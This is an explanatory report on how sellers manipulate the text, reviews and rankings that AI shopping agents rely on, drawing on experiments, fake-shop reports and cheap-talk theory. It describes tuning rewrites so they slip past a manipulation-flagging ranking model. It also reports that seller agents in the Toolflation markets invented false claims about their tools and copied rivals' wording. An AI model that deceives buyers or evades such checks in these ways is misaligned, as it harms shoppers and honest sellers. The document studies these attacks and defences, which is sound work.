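# Designing agent-mediated marketplaces that resist strategic content manipulation

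## What is an agent-mediated marketplace, and what counts as manipulating its content?

An agent-mediated marketplace is a market in which AI agents choose, and sometimes sell, on behalf of people or firms. A *buyer agent* is an AI system that compares offers and recommends or buys for a user. Amazon's shopping assistant is a buyer agent, and so is ChatGPT when someone asks it which vacuum cleaner to get. A *seller agent* writes listings or negotiates for a seller. The *platform* hosts the listings, ranks them, collects reviews and sets the rules.

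Buyer agents choose products largely by reading about them, so sellers have a reason to write for the agents. *Content manipulation* means changing text, ratings or reviews to increase a product's sales without improving the product or better informing its buyers. Sellers did this to human shoppers and search engines long before AI agents existed. But many shoppers' agents run on the same model, so wording that sways one agent may well sway the rest.

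### One purchase, step by step

Take a shopper who asks an agent for a water bottle under $25 that can go in the dishwasher.

The shopper writes the request, and no seller can alter it, but requests are usually incomplete. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that the payments company Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance in autumn 2026. Many of the agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the TV had to work for gaming. When the shopper leaves something open, the agent has to decide it using text that other people wrote.

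The agent or the platform then retrieves candidate bottles from a catalogue, most of which sellers supply. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that merchants send ChatGPT their product feeds and promotions through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for such exchanges. Shopify, which runs the software behind millions of online shops, passes on its merchants' data automatically. A platform can reject a feed or correct an entry, but the seller supplies the initial title, description and list of features.

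The platform then ranks the candidates. Sellers supply many of the inputs to the ranking, and some buy placement. Outsiders often cannot tell how much weight each input carries. For example, Google did not disclose how carts rank when it launched its Universal Cart in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*). Rank matters even when an agent can see every option at once. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and shuffled the products between trials. All three of the 2025 models they studied favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also leaned towards the leftmost column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns. A change in an agent's choice caused only by an option's position in the list is called an *order effect*.

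The agent now reads about products on the shopper's behalf. Amazon says its assistant draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and pages from across the web, including publications such as *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue*. Sellers write the listings, buyers and people posing as buyers write the reviews and answers, and journalists, bloggers and anyone else with a website write the rest. Zac and Gal point out in an article on AI shopping advice that shoppers used to consult these sources one at a time and could decide how far to trust each, whereas a chatbot blends them into a single recommendation. The shopper can then no longer discount the seller's share of the recommendation, so only the agent can do it.

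When sellers also have agents, some content is created only when a buyer agent asks for it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates such a market, in which customer and business agents search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. A seller agent can tell each customer something different, so the platform has no fixed listing to inspect beforehand, although it can keep the messages if it carries them.

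The agent then chooses, and the shopper may or may not review the result. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) describes how users of ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment tool for agents, check the final cart and confirm each purchase. Amazon's assistant can also buy an item without asking again once its price falls to a level the customer set earlier. Confirmation will catch a wrong colour or a surprising price, but it is a weak guard against manipulated text, because the shopper sees the bottle in the cart and probably not the better one that the agent passed over.

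After delivery, the buyer may rate the bottle, review it or return it. An attacker can add ratings and reviews through *fake identities*, meaning many accounts that one person or firm runs to post them. All of this affects how products are ranked for the next shopper and what is read about them. Sales also affect ranking. Amazon's conventional search tends to favour best sellers, as Zac and Gal note, so sales that a seller wins by manipulation can keep raising the product's rank after the manipulative text is gone.

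### How far agent shopping has spread

Retailers' own assistants are the most established form. Amazon launched its assistant as Rufus in February 2024 and renamed it Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. It was available to all US customers as of October 29, 2026, when Amazon updated its account of the service. Walmart has an assistant called Sparky, and Home Depot extended its own, Magic Apron, to all its stores in August. Wahba reports that the consulting firm Kearney credited Amazon's assistant with $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the business.

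General chatbots have had more trouble introducing checkout. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, starting with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, OpenAI acknowledged that the first version was not flexible enough and returned checkout to merchants. Walmart's conversion rate had been three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than when shoppers were sent to its own site, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). OpenAI later returned to payments with a wallet, which it opened to US Pro subscribers in an announcement dated November 13 (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). In early December, it began adding Plus subscribers who hold American Express cards. Google's Universal Cart takes payment inside Search and the Gemini app in the US. Google plans to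 bring it to Canada, Australia and the UK next but has not named the EU, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*. Direct checkout in Google's AI Mode and Gemini was already due to reach Canadian shoppers in November, according to Osmundson (2026) in *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*.

That checkout runs on the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that lets an agent find a merchant's products, fill a cart, pay and track the order without a custom connection to each shop. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) gives an undated count of only 26 sites that had adopted it. Retailers also differ over whether to admit outside agents. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon blocks them, the shopping channel QVC lets them buy, and the fashion group Tapestry offers its goods in Google's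 AI tools but closes its own site's checkout to agents. In September Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). These choices affect how well an agent can be defended against manipulation. When Amazon's assistant shops in Amazon's store, Amazon runs both the buyer agent and the platform, so it can check a listing against its own records of returns and complaints. An outside agent can generally use only what the page displays.

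AI assistants still account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain that Wahba cites, and only 57% of the shopping trips in Visa's test ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. But traffic understates the agents' influence on what people buy. PYMNTS estimates that about 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, and found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases closed on Amazon's website. A seller who sways an agent's advice profits even when the shopper, rather than the agent, makes the purchase.

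### Three channels, and the line between informing and misleading

Sellers can reach a buyer agent through their own listings, through ratings and reviews, or through third-party pages. The listing is the easiest to change, since the seller controls every word, and the easiest to trace, since the seller's name is on it. Reviews are supposed to come from other people, so a seller who fakes them must recruit or invent reviewers and pay for each review, and the platform must work out who was behind them. The platform cannot delete third-party pages, such as a "best water bottles" article that a seller has paid for or published under another name. Whoever runs the buyer agent can only decide how much weight to give these pages.

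Plenty of writing for agents is harmless or useful. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means rewriting content so that AI systems show or choose it more often, and it can inform or mislead. For example, Amazon suggests "Is this water bottle dishwasher safe?" as a sample question for its assistant. Suppose a manufacturer's tests show that its bottle is dishwasher safe, but its listing doesn't say so. If the manufacturer adds a line saying so, agents start recommending the bottle to people who own dishwashers, and those people get what they wanted. If a rival whose bottle warps in the heat adds the same line, it is making an *unsupported claim*, a statement in a listing that the seller's own evidence about the product does not support.

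The two sellers used identical words, so an agent that reads nothing else will respond to both in the same way. A filter that looks only at wording can't tell them apart either, because that requires evidence about the bottle. Economists call a claim *cheap talk* when it costs nothing to make and the agent has no such evidence.

A good deal of copy falls between the tested bottle and the warping one because it is neither false nor informative, such as a line about the bottle "serious hikers trust". If such a line changes the agent's choice, it counts as manipulation under our definition, though hardly anyone would call it fraud. Sales measurements don't show whether a rewrite is manipulative. When Allouah and colleagues had a seller agent rewrite product descriptions, the products gained 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share on average, but better information, empty persuasion or a mixture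 could produce a gain of that size.

An agent's operator can also steer buyers, which is a separate problem from sellers manipulating content. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to spend on clothing at Amazon. Those whose chatbot had instructions to push more expensive items spent over a euro more on average than those who used ordinary search, and the products they bought had no better ratings. This happened without any seller changing content. Defences against sellers rely on the platform and the agent's operator wanting good choices for the buyer, so they don't protect buyers from an operator with other aims.

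### What manipulation earns

A seller who is thinking only of profit will manipulate when the extra profit exceeds the cost of the content plus the expected penalty:

gain = (margin × extra sales per day × days it lasts) − cost of the content − (probability of being caught × penalty)

Margin is the profit on one unit. Extra sales per day depend on how strongly agents respond to the change and how many purchases they make. Allouah and colleagues model the response with a conditional logit, a standard model of choice. Each product has a score, and the chance that the agent picks it is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Eight equally attractive bottles therefore have a 12.5% chance each. If new wording raises one bottle's score by 0.5, its chance rises to about 19%. In a category where agents make 50 purchases a day, that is roughly three extra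 sales.

With a margin of $10 and an effect that lasts 30 days, those three daily sales bring in $900. Let the content cost $100, and let the seller face a 10% chance of a $2,000 penalty, an expected $200. The gain is $600. A platform could bring it to zero by catching 40% of such sellers instead of 10%, or by raising the penalty to $8,000. It could also remove the content after 10 days, or the buyer agent could respond so much less that the seller gets one extra sale a day instead of three. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic carries over.)

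| Term in the gain | Defences that act on it |
|---|---|
| Margin | Higher platform fees, which honest sellers pay as well |
| Extra sales per day | Buyer agents that respond less to wording and position; rankings that rely less on what sellers can change |
| Days it lasts | Faster removal of content; quicker use of returns and complaints |
| Cost of the content | Reviews from verified purchases only; new accounts that cost more to open |
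| Probability of being caught | Detection of fake reviews; checks of claims against evidence |
| Penalty | Suspension, legal fines, and *warrants*: money a seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if the claim proves false |

Some defences act on several terms at once. Detection that leads to removal raises the chance of a penalty and shortens the campaign. The duration can also shrink unintentionally. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues saw market share shift substantially between products, so wording fitted to one version of a model may be less effective with the next.

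The weakest deterrent differs by channel. A seller agent can now rewrite a listing in a single pass at almost no cost, so if nobody checks the claims, even a few extra sales make the rewrite profitable. Each fake review, however, costs money. Penalties deter sellers only up to what they stand to lose, and the owner of a week-old account can abandon it and open another.

### What a defence costs

*Harm under manipulation* is different from the manipulating seller's gain. It includes both how much worse buyers' choices become when sellers manipulate and the sales that honest sellers lose to those who do. For example, if manipulated text moves sales between two equally good bottles, the honest seller loses many sales even though buyers lose nothing.

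Defences also do harm, which is clearest when nobody is manipulating anything. *Accuracy cost* is how much worse a defence makes choices when there is no manipulation. An agent that disregards reviews is immune to fake ones, but it also misses forty genuine complaints about a leaking lid. *Honest-seller damage* is the sales that truthful sellers lose because a defence wrongly penalises them, as when a filter wrongly flags the tested bottle's dishwasher claim as false and hides the listing. Honest-seller damage can occur without any accuracy cost. If an equally good bottle takes the hidden one's place, the shopper is no worse off, but the manufacturer still loses the sale.

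An agent that ignored all content and picked one of the eight bottles at random could not be manipulated through text or reviews, provided no seller could list the same bottle twice. But it would be useless, because it would find the best bottle only one time in eight. An agent that believes everything it reads may choose very well until someone lies to it. Every practical design falls between these two, and the right balance depends on how common manipulation is. If sellers manipulate one search in ten, a defence is worth having only if it prevents more than nine times as much harm in a manipulated search as it causes in a clean one. This calculation treats buyers' losses and sellers' lost sales as comparable, although different people bear them.

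## How much can one seller gain by writing for the agent?

A single AI rewrite gains a seller an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share, but most rewrites have no measurable effect and a few gain a fifth of the market or more. These figures come from ACES, a mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, and are still the cleanest measurement of what one seller can gain from wording alone.

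### What moves a buyer agent

ACES uses eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent gets a screenshot of all eight products in a category and a request to buy a good one for a typical person. It can't open product pages or read reviews, so it has to choose based on the text on the screen, the price, the star rating, the number of reviews and any badges.

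The researchers generated 500 versions of the shop for each category. In each version they shuffled the positions, nudged the prices, ratings and review counts, and handed out badges at random. Since chance decided which products carried a badge, a difference in sales between badged and unbadged versions of a product must come from the badge and not from the product's quality. They then fitted the conditional logit described earlier, giving each product this score:

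score = position + badges + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product constant + random term

The product constant covers everything that stays fixed about a product, such as its brand and its usual description. The table shows what the fitted model implies for a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The top-row figures are calculated from the published coefficients, and the other figures come directly from the researchers.

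| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The platform controls the strongest of these factors, position and the "Overall Pick" badge. But sellers can influence their ratings, and an extra tenth of a star has roughly the same effect as a good rewrite, which helps explain why some sellers pay for reviews.

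A product's position has a large effect on how often an agent picks it, and the effect differs by model. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a given product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Of the three models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the two right-hand columns, so no single position is best for sellers. The effects persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot of the web page with a plain list of product data, where Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

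Position also affects how much good wording helps. Because effects add up in the score, a rewrite that adds 0.5 to the score raises a product's chance of being chosen from 4.5% to about 7% in a poor position, but from 25% to about 35% in a good one. If rewrites work this way, sellers who already have good placement gain the most from optimizing their text.

Agents sometimes fail to reward small genuine advantages. In a separate test with eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one of the others 28.7% of the time. When one listing was 1% cheaper instead, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it in 9.3% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no such mistakes.

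### What a rewrite earned

To measure the value of wording, the researchers first recorded 200 purchases in each category with the original text. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold. They gave a seller agent the screenshot, the product's list of features and every rival's market share, and told it to make the description more appealing to the buyer agent without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They put the new description in the shop and repeated the same 200 shuffles, so only the text had changed.

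The chosen products gained an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was buying, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain with Claude is only just distinguishable from zero. The rewrite had a statistically significant effect in six of the 24 combinations of eight categories and three models, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Those six gains ranged from 9 to 23.6 points. The largest was for an iPhone cover sold to Gemini, and a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

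The 25% success rate is for a single attempt with no testing. Anyone can query the models that buyer agents run on, so a seller can test several drafts in a mock shop and publish only one that works. A seller who does this would probably succeed more often.

To convert these share gains into money, suppose that agents buy 50 water bottles a day, that the three models each handle a third of the purchases, and that each sale earns the seller $10. The share gains are measured, but the other figures in this example are invented. The average gain across the models is 4.4 percentage points, which comes to 2.2 extra sales a day and about $660 over 30 days. If the rewrite costs $5 and every claim in it is true, the seller gains roughly $650.

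Suppose the seller gets the same increase from an unsupported claim, with a 10% chance of a $2,000 penalty. The gain falls to about $450, so lying is still profitable, and the platform would have to catch a third of such sellers to deter it. The result depends heavily on how much agents buy. With 5 purchases a day instead of 50, the extra sales bring in only $66, and the seller loses about $140 on average by lying. The break-even point is around 16 purchases a day. A penalty that deters false claims while few people shop through agents may therefore stop deterring them as agent shopping grows.

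The payoff also depends on luck. A seller whose false claim has no effect on any model loses $205 on average, while one whose claim gains 23.6 points with Gemini and nothing with the other two models earns about $1,180 before costs. Testing drafts in advance makes the gamble attractive because it screens out most failures before the seller risks a penalty.

Thirty days may be optimistic, however. The Gemini update that shifted demand between products also switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top row. Updates protect buyers only briefly, since the seller can run the rewriting agent again, but they make staying ahead more expensive for the seller.

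The models in these experiments date from 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they were too slow for shopping. In a later poster, Allouah and colleagues extended the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. Order effects still differed by model, "Sponsored" badges still hurt the products that carried them, and AI-written descriptions could still raise market share significantly. Those models have also been superseded, so the direction of the effects is better established than their current size. The vague request used in the experiments probably inflates the effects, because an agent that has to find a dishwasher-safe bottle under $25 is harder to sway than one asked for something a typical person would like.

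### Tuning the rewrite against five engines

A second experiment has the strength of using more specific requests. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) collected 13,746 shopping queries from a Reddit forum about durable products and paired each with ten Amazon listings. The queries average 59 words and give many details about budgets, past disappointments and preferred brands. One shopper, for example, wants a toaster that won't throw the toast on the floor. A language model ranks the ten listings for the query, a second model rewrites one randomly chosen listing without seeing the query, and the first model ranks them all again. The experiment measures how many places the rewritten listing climbs.

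The simplest strategy was to ask a chatbot to optimize the description so that a language model would rank it higher. When GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting, listings rose by just under 0.6 places on average across five ranking models. When GPT-4o-mini did it, they fell by 0.36 places. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 fifteen prompts based on common marketing advice, and only four matched or beat the plain request. Advertising language lowered a listing by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. Longer descriptions did no better than short ones.

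They then automated the search for a good prompt:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites a batch of 100 listings by following the current prompt.
2. Four ranking models rank the results, and the system records the average change in rank for each.
3. Another copy of GPT-4.1 reads these results and the history of earlier attempts, then proposes a new prompt meant to help most where the last one did worst.
4. After 20 batches, the system keeps whichever prompt scored best on a separate set of 500 listings.

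The researchers ran this tuning from each of the fifteen starting prompts and tested the best prompt from each run on five ranking models, two of which (GPT-5 and Claude) were not used in the tuning. Rank improved over the starting prompt in 63 of the 75 combinations of prompt and model. All fifteen prompts also converged on text that keeps the facts, uses the words a buyer would search for and is easy to scan.

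But much of that improvement comes from repairing bad prompts. One deliberately bad starting prompt told the model to turn the listing into a short story, which lowered listings by more than four places. Tuning brought the change back to around zero. Compared with the original listing, the best tuned prompt gained about 0.3 places on average across the five ranking models. On GPT-5, none of the fifteen prompts gained more than 0.11 places. The one-sentence request did better than that when GPT-5 or Claude did the rewriting, so a seller would have gained more from a stronger rewriting model than from a better prompt.

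### Did better content earn the gains?

As a defence, the ranking prompt also told the model to move manipulative descriptions down and to list any products whose descriptions looked questionable. Bagga and colleagues tested this against fourteen attacks, including fabricated evidence, fake awards and instructions aimed at the ranking model. The more often a model flagged an attack, the less the attack raised the listing's rank. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks and moved those listings down. DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini were more lenient.

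In a stronger test, the attacker could adapt. The researchers used their tuning system to search for prompts that would rank well without being flagged, starting from three manipulative prompts and an ordinary one that asked for a confident tone. Across all four, the share of flagged listings fell by 60 percentage points and rank improved by 2.2 places. With a prompt that called for extravagant superlatives, every listing was flagged at first and listings lost 4.1 places on GPT-5, but after tuning, under 8% were flagged and listings gained half a place. The tuned versions of the manipulative prompts told the rewriter to use neutral, factual prose and avoid exaggeration.

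The researchers conclude that, with the clause in place, the remaining gains came from better content, not manipulation. This is good evidence about style. If blatant hype lowers a listing's rank and plain description raises it, sellers who want to rank higher will move towards plain description, which makes listings more useful.

A model that sees only the listings cannot catch a false claim made in calm prose, so its judgment is weaker evidence about truth. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites with the original listings and scored them 91 out of 100 for faithfulness, with none below 77. But those rewrites came from one of the ordinary tuned prompts, which included an instruction to preserve the facts, and a seller who wants to lie would leave that instruction out.

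The ordinary prompt in the adaptive test asked only for a confident, assertive tone. Tuning sharply reduced its flag rate on all five models, so many of its rewritten listings must have been flagged before tuning. If those listings kept to the facts, the clause was penalising honest sellers for sounding confident. This would most harm sellers who have never tested their copy on a language model.

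Rank is also a poor measure of what buyers get. Ten products share ten places, so when one listing rises by half a place, its rivals together fall by half a place. Buyers benefit if the rewrite adds something relevant that the original description left out, but they lose if the original order was right. An average gain could reflect either, since the experiment rewrites a listing chosen at random, whether or not it suits the query. The effect on buyers may often be small, because people who checked samples of the queries judged almost nine of the ten listings relevant. The effect on sellers depends on where the change occurs. If the agent buys only its top choice, a seller gains nothing when its listing climbs from seventh place to sixth.

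### When the seller can talk back

Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, does measure how well each purchase serves the customer, which is possible because the researchers invented both the customers and the businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking, and the businesses are Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The customer's agent starts without information about which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the business's agent starts without the customer's budget. They get this information by exchanging messages.

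With ideal search results, the leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but their performance dropped sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, an order effect based on time rather than position on a page. Replying quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. A fast reply can make content manipulation more profitable, though it isn't manipulation itself, because a seller who replies first with an exaggerated offer may never be compared with an honest rival.

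Deception also worked in a run with 100 buyer agents and 300 seller agents described by Sumsub (2025), an identity-verification company with an obvious interest in the subject. Malicious sellers easily fooled the buyers with tactics that included fake reviews. Faced with many search results, the buyers tended to take the first offer that was good enough, so competition among sellers did little to protect them. The businesses were imaginary and the models date from 2025, so the experiment is better evidence that this weakness exists than of how much money a real seller could make from it.

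### Fake deals and fake shops

Newer models still fall for obviously fake deals. In a test published in late November, Manic (2026), *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, had nine AI models do Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought the fake deal in 37% of runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it, so if the runs were spread evenly, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

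With so many runs, the average is precise, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of bait. The test also comes from a columnist at a trade publication for search marketers. The 37% can't be compared with the share gains in ACES, which compare the same product before and after a rewrite. The test does show that an agent can fail at a much easier task than spotting a subtly misleading description. The zero for Claude Opus suggests that such failures are avoidable.

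Assistants also send people to deceptive shops. Podqi, a firm that monitors infringements of intellectual property, asked three chatbots where to buy some 151 brands. According to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), risky sites, which impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned the shopper away. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, about one answer in twenty recommended a risky shop. Results were worst for small brands, and fake sites were especially likely to appear in answers about a brand's regional websites.

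Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports a higher figure from the same firm, with more than 18% of answers counted as bad, but that count includes answers that drew on any fake, infringing or invalid website. In one of them, Perplexity told people looking for the clothing brand Stussy that us-stussy.com was its official site and the best place to find authentic items. The real address is stussy.com. Podqi sells protection against such websites and chose the questions, so its percentages apply to questions about where to buy a brand, not to shopping in general.

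Other reports show that the problem exists without measuring how common it is. By mid-November, the data aggregator Spokeo had found 65 stores imitating 60 brands. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) attributes their spread to AI tools that make convincing copies easy to build, and Focal News adds that a copy now takes hours instead of days or weeks. The count doesn't show how many shoppers were sent to these stores by an assistant. In June, TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers. According to Automated Home, these included copies of the homeware chain Dunelm and the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley. Russell & Bromley's own website had closed after the company went into administration, so the fakes had no genuine site to compete against.

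None of these reports shows that the scammers wrote their pages with chatbots in mind. A site that copies a real shop's logo, photographs and descriptions may fool an assistant for the same reasons it fools a person. But writing for chatbots can work. Landymore mentions a BBC journalist who easily got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater.

A fake shop is also much more profitable than a misleading listing. If its operator ships nothing, nearly the whole price is margin. The site is cheap to build, and a platform's suspension barely deters someone who can register another address the same afternoon. In the water bottle example, taking $25 and shipping nothing earns two and a half times the honest margin, and the operator avoids the $2,000 penalty if nobody can find them. Defenders can therefore limit the gain mainly through two of the six terms in the gain accounting: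 how often agents send buyers to the shop and how many days it stays up.

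## What happens when every seller optimizes at once?

The market-share gains in the previous section went to one seller whose rivals changed nothing. Those gains shrink when rivals copy the rewrite. In the first section's example, eight equally attractive bottles each have a 12.5% share of agents' purchases. The first seller to add 0.5 to its score rises to 19%. If four sellers do it, each of the four has about 16%, and if all eight do, everyone is back at 12.5% and has paid for a rewrite. But a seller that doesn't rewrite when the other seven do falls to 8%, so even the last seller gains 4.5 points by rewriting.

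Experiments also show gains shrinking as optimization spreads. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, cites a benchmark in which gains fell as more documents adopted a technique, and warns that tests with a single optimizer can't predict what happens when everyone optimizes. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), the first brand to optimize gained a lot, then lost much of its lead as competitors copied it. Optimization methods are already adapting to competition. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) presents a system that reads the competing documents before deciding how to rewrite.

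When every seller inflates its text, buyers lose if that text was what distinguished good products from bad ones. If the sellers' efforts only cancelled each other out, sellers would waste money but buyers would be no worse off.

### Why free claims lose their meaning

Suppose 100 shoppers who own dishwashers each buy a bottle from one of two sellers, who both charge $25. One bottle has passed its dishwasher tests, costs $15 to make and earns $10 a sale. The other warps in the dishwasher, costs $11 to make and earns $14 a sale. The shoppers' agents accept any claim that a bottle is dishwasher-safe, and nobody checks claims or fines liars. If only one seller makes the claim, that seller gets all 100 sales. Otherwise, the two sellers split the sales. Each cell in the table gives the tested bottle's profit first.

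| | Warping bottle: no claim | Warping bottle: claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested bottle: claim** | $1,000, $0 | $500, $700 |
| **Tested bottle: no claim** | $500, $700 | $0, $1,400 |

Each seller earns more by making the claim, whatever the other does, so both make it. They then split the sales as they would have if neither had made it, and fifty shoppers get a bottle that warps. A more suspicious agent could expect the claim from both sellers and ignore it, but it would do no better because it would still have to choose between two identical listings.

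Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a better-informed sender can tell a receiver through costless messages. When their interests partly overlap, the sender can credibly report a range but not an exact value, and the closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn. A seller who pays for returns shares some of the shopper's interest, because shoppers send back warped bottles, but one who wants the sale regardless of the truth shares none. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses a sender who always wants the receiver to take the highest possible action. In a single encounter, that sender's messages carry no information, because the sender would use whichever message got the best response, whether or not it was true. The receiver therefore acts on what she already believed.

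But openly self-interested sellers can sometimes inform shoppers. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that all the messages such a seller uses must bring it the same payoff, since otherwise it would send only the most profitable one. A shop that earns the same on every bottle it stocks can meet this condition. It gains nothing by recommending the wrong bottle, so a shopper can believe it when it names its best. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) finds that a biased expert can also inform people by comparing qualities, as in "this bottle is better at keeping water cold than at surviving a dishwasher". The praise is credible because it comes with a concession. Neither result makes the dishwasher claim above credible, because that claim makes a bottle more attractive without giving anything up.

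The tested bottle's maker now faces the problem that *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) made famous with used cars. It earns $500 but could earn $700 by switching to the cheaper plastic, since agents can't see the difference. The price may also fall. If a sound bottle is worth $30 to a shopper and a warping one $12, a bottle equally likely to be either is worth $21. That value drops as makers of sound bottles switch or leave, and once fewer than one bottle in six is sound, shoppers won't pay the $15 it costs to make a sound one. Sound bottles then disappear from the market, although shoppers would gladly have paid for bottles they knew were sound.

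Real buyer agents are closer to the trusting kind than the suspicious kind. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of software tools. Four uncheckable phrases of praise, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as a verifiable specification did. If both tools carry the praise, the advantage cancels out, as it does with the bottles. Wang calculates that adding praise is still each seller's best move in a two-tool market unless it costs more than 82% to 92% of the traffic from an equal split. When the two listings were identical, the models picked whichever came first about 72 points more often.

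### Ten sellers, with the truth known in advance

The theory predicts what profit-seeking sellers will do, but seller agents are language models and may not fully follow the profit incentive. To test this, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets for data tools in *Toolflation*. These tools are paid programs that fetch facts, such as a product's price, for an AI agent. They chose tools because, unlike most products, tools can be run in advance to check which claims are true.

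The researchers took ten popular tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from the online store Apify. For each platform, they picked 30 products or accounts and 12 facts about each, which made 360 questions, and ran every tool on every product or account before the market opened. Results varied widely. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions and the second best 83%, while four answered none, including a database of sellers' contact details. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram.

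In each round, a buyer agent received each of the 360 questions in a fresh session. It saw ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters each, in random order, and picked a tool. It did not see vendors' names, usage counts or the inputs each tool accepted, and it was told that all the tools cost the same.

Ten seller agents, one per tool, then had 19 chances to rewrite their tools' descriptions. Each saw its tool's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real record of its output, along with every rival's current description and how often buyers had picked each tool. Their only objective was to be selected more often in the next round. Allouah and colleagues had told their seller agent not to invent features, but the instructions here didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. There were 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two buyer agents (Claude Code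 and Codex) and two platforms.

In all 20, the descriptions came to claim more facts than the vendors' originals did. The researchers call this "toolflation", by analogy with inflation, in which money buys less as more of it circulates. The table shows the Amazon markets at the start and over the last five rounds. A claim counts as false if the tool returns the claimed fact for fewer than half of the products.

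| Seller model | False claims per description | Best tool's share of choices | Buyer success, Claude Code | Buyer success, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' originals) | 0.4 | 63% | 88% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.9 | 70% | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1 | 49% | 93% | 83% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.6 | 47% | 94% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.2 | 21% | 90% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.6 | 11% | 31% | 29% |

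Under four of the models, buyers succeeded about as often as before. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, their success rate fell almost to chance on Amazon and from 74–80% to 40% on Instagram. The drop occurred with both buyer agents, and again in repeat runs of one of the Amazon markets with two more random seeds.

The Gemini sellers invented claims and copied each other. About half of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the output record they had been shown, so these were not honest mistakes about how the tool behaves on other products. The sellers also borrowed wording from the best-selling tools. In one Amazon round, six tools opened with the same sentence as the product scraper they had copied. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and took the first one listed in 61% to 79% of cases, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Because the tools were listed in random order,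 this was effectively a random choice.

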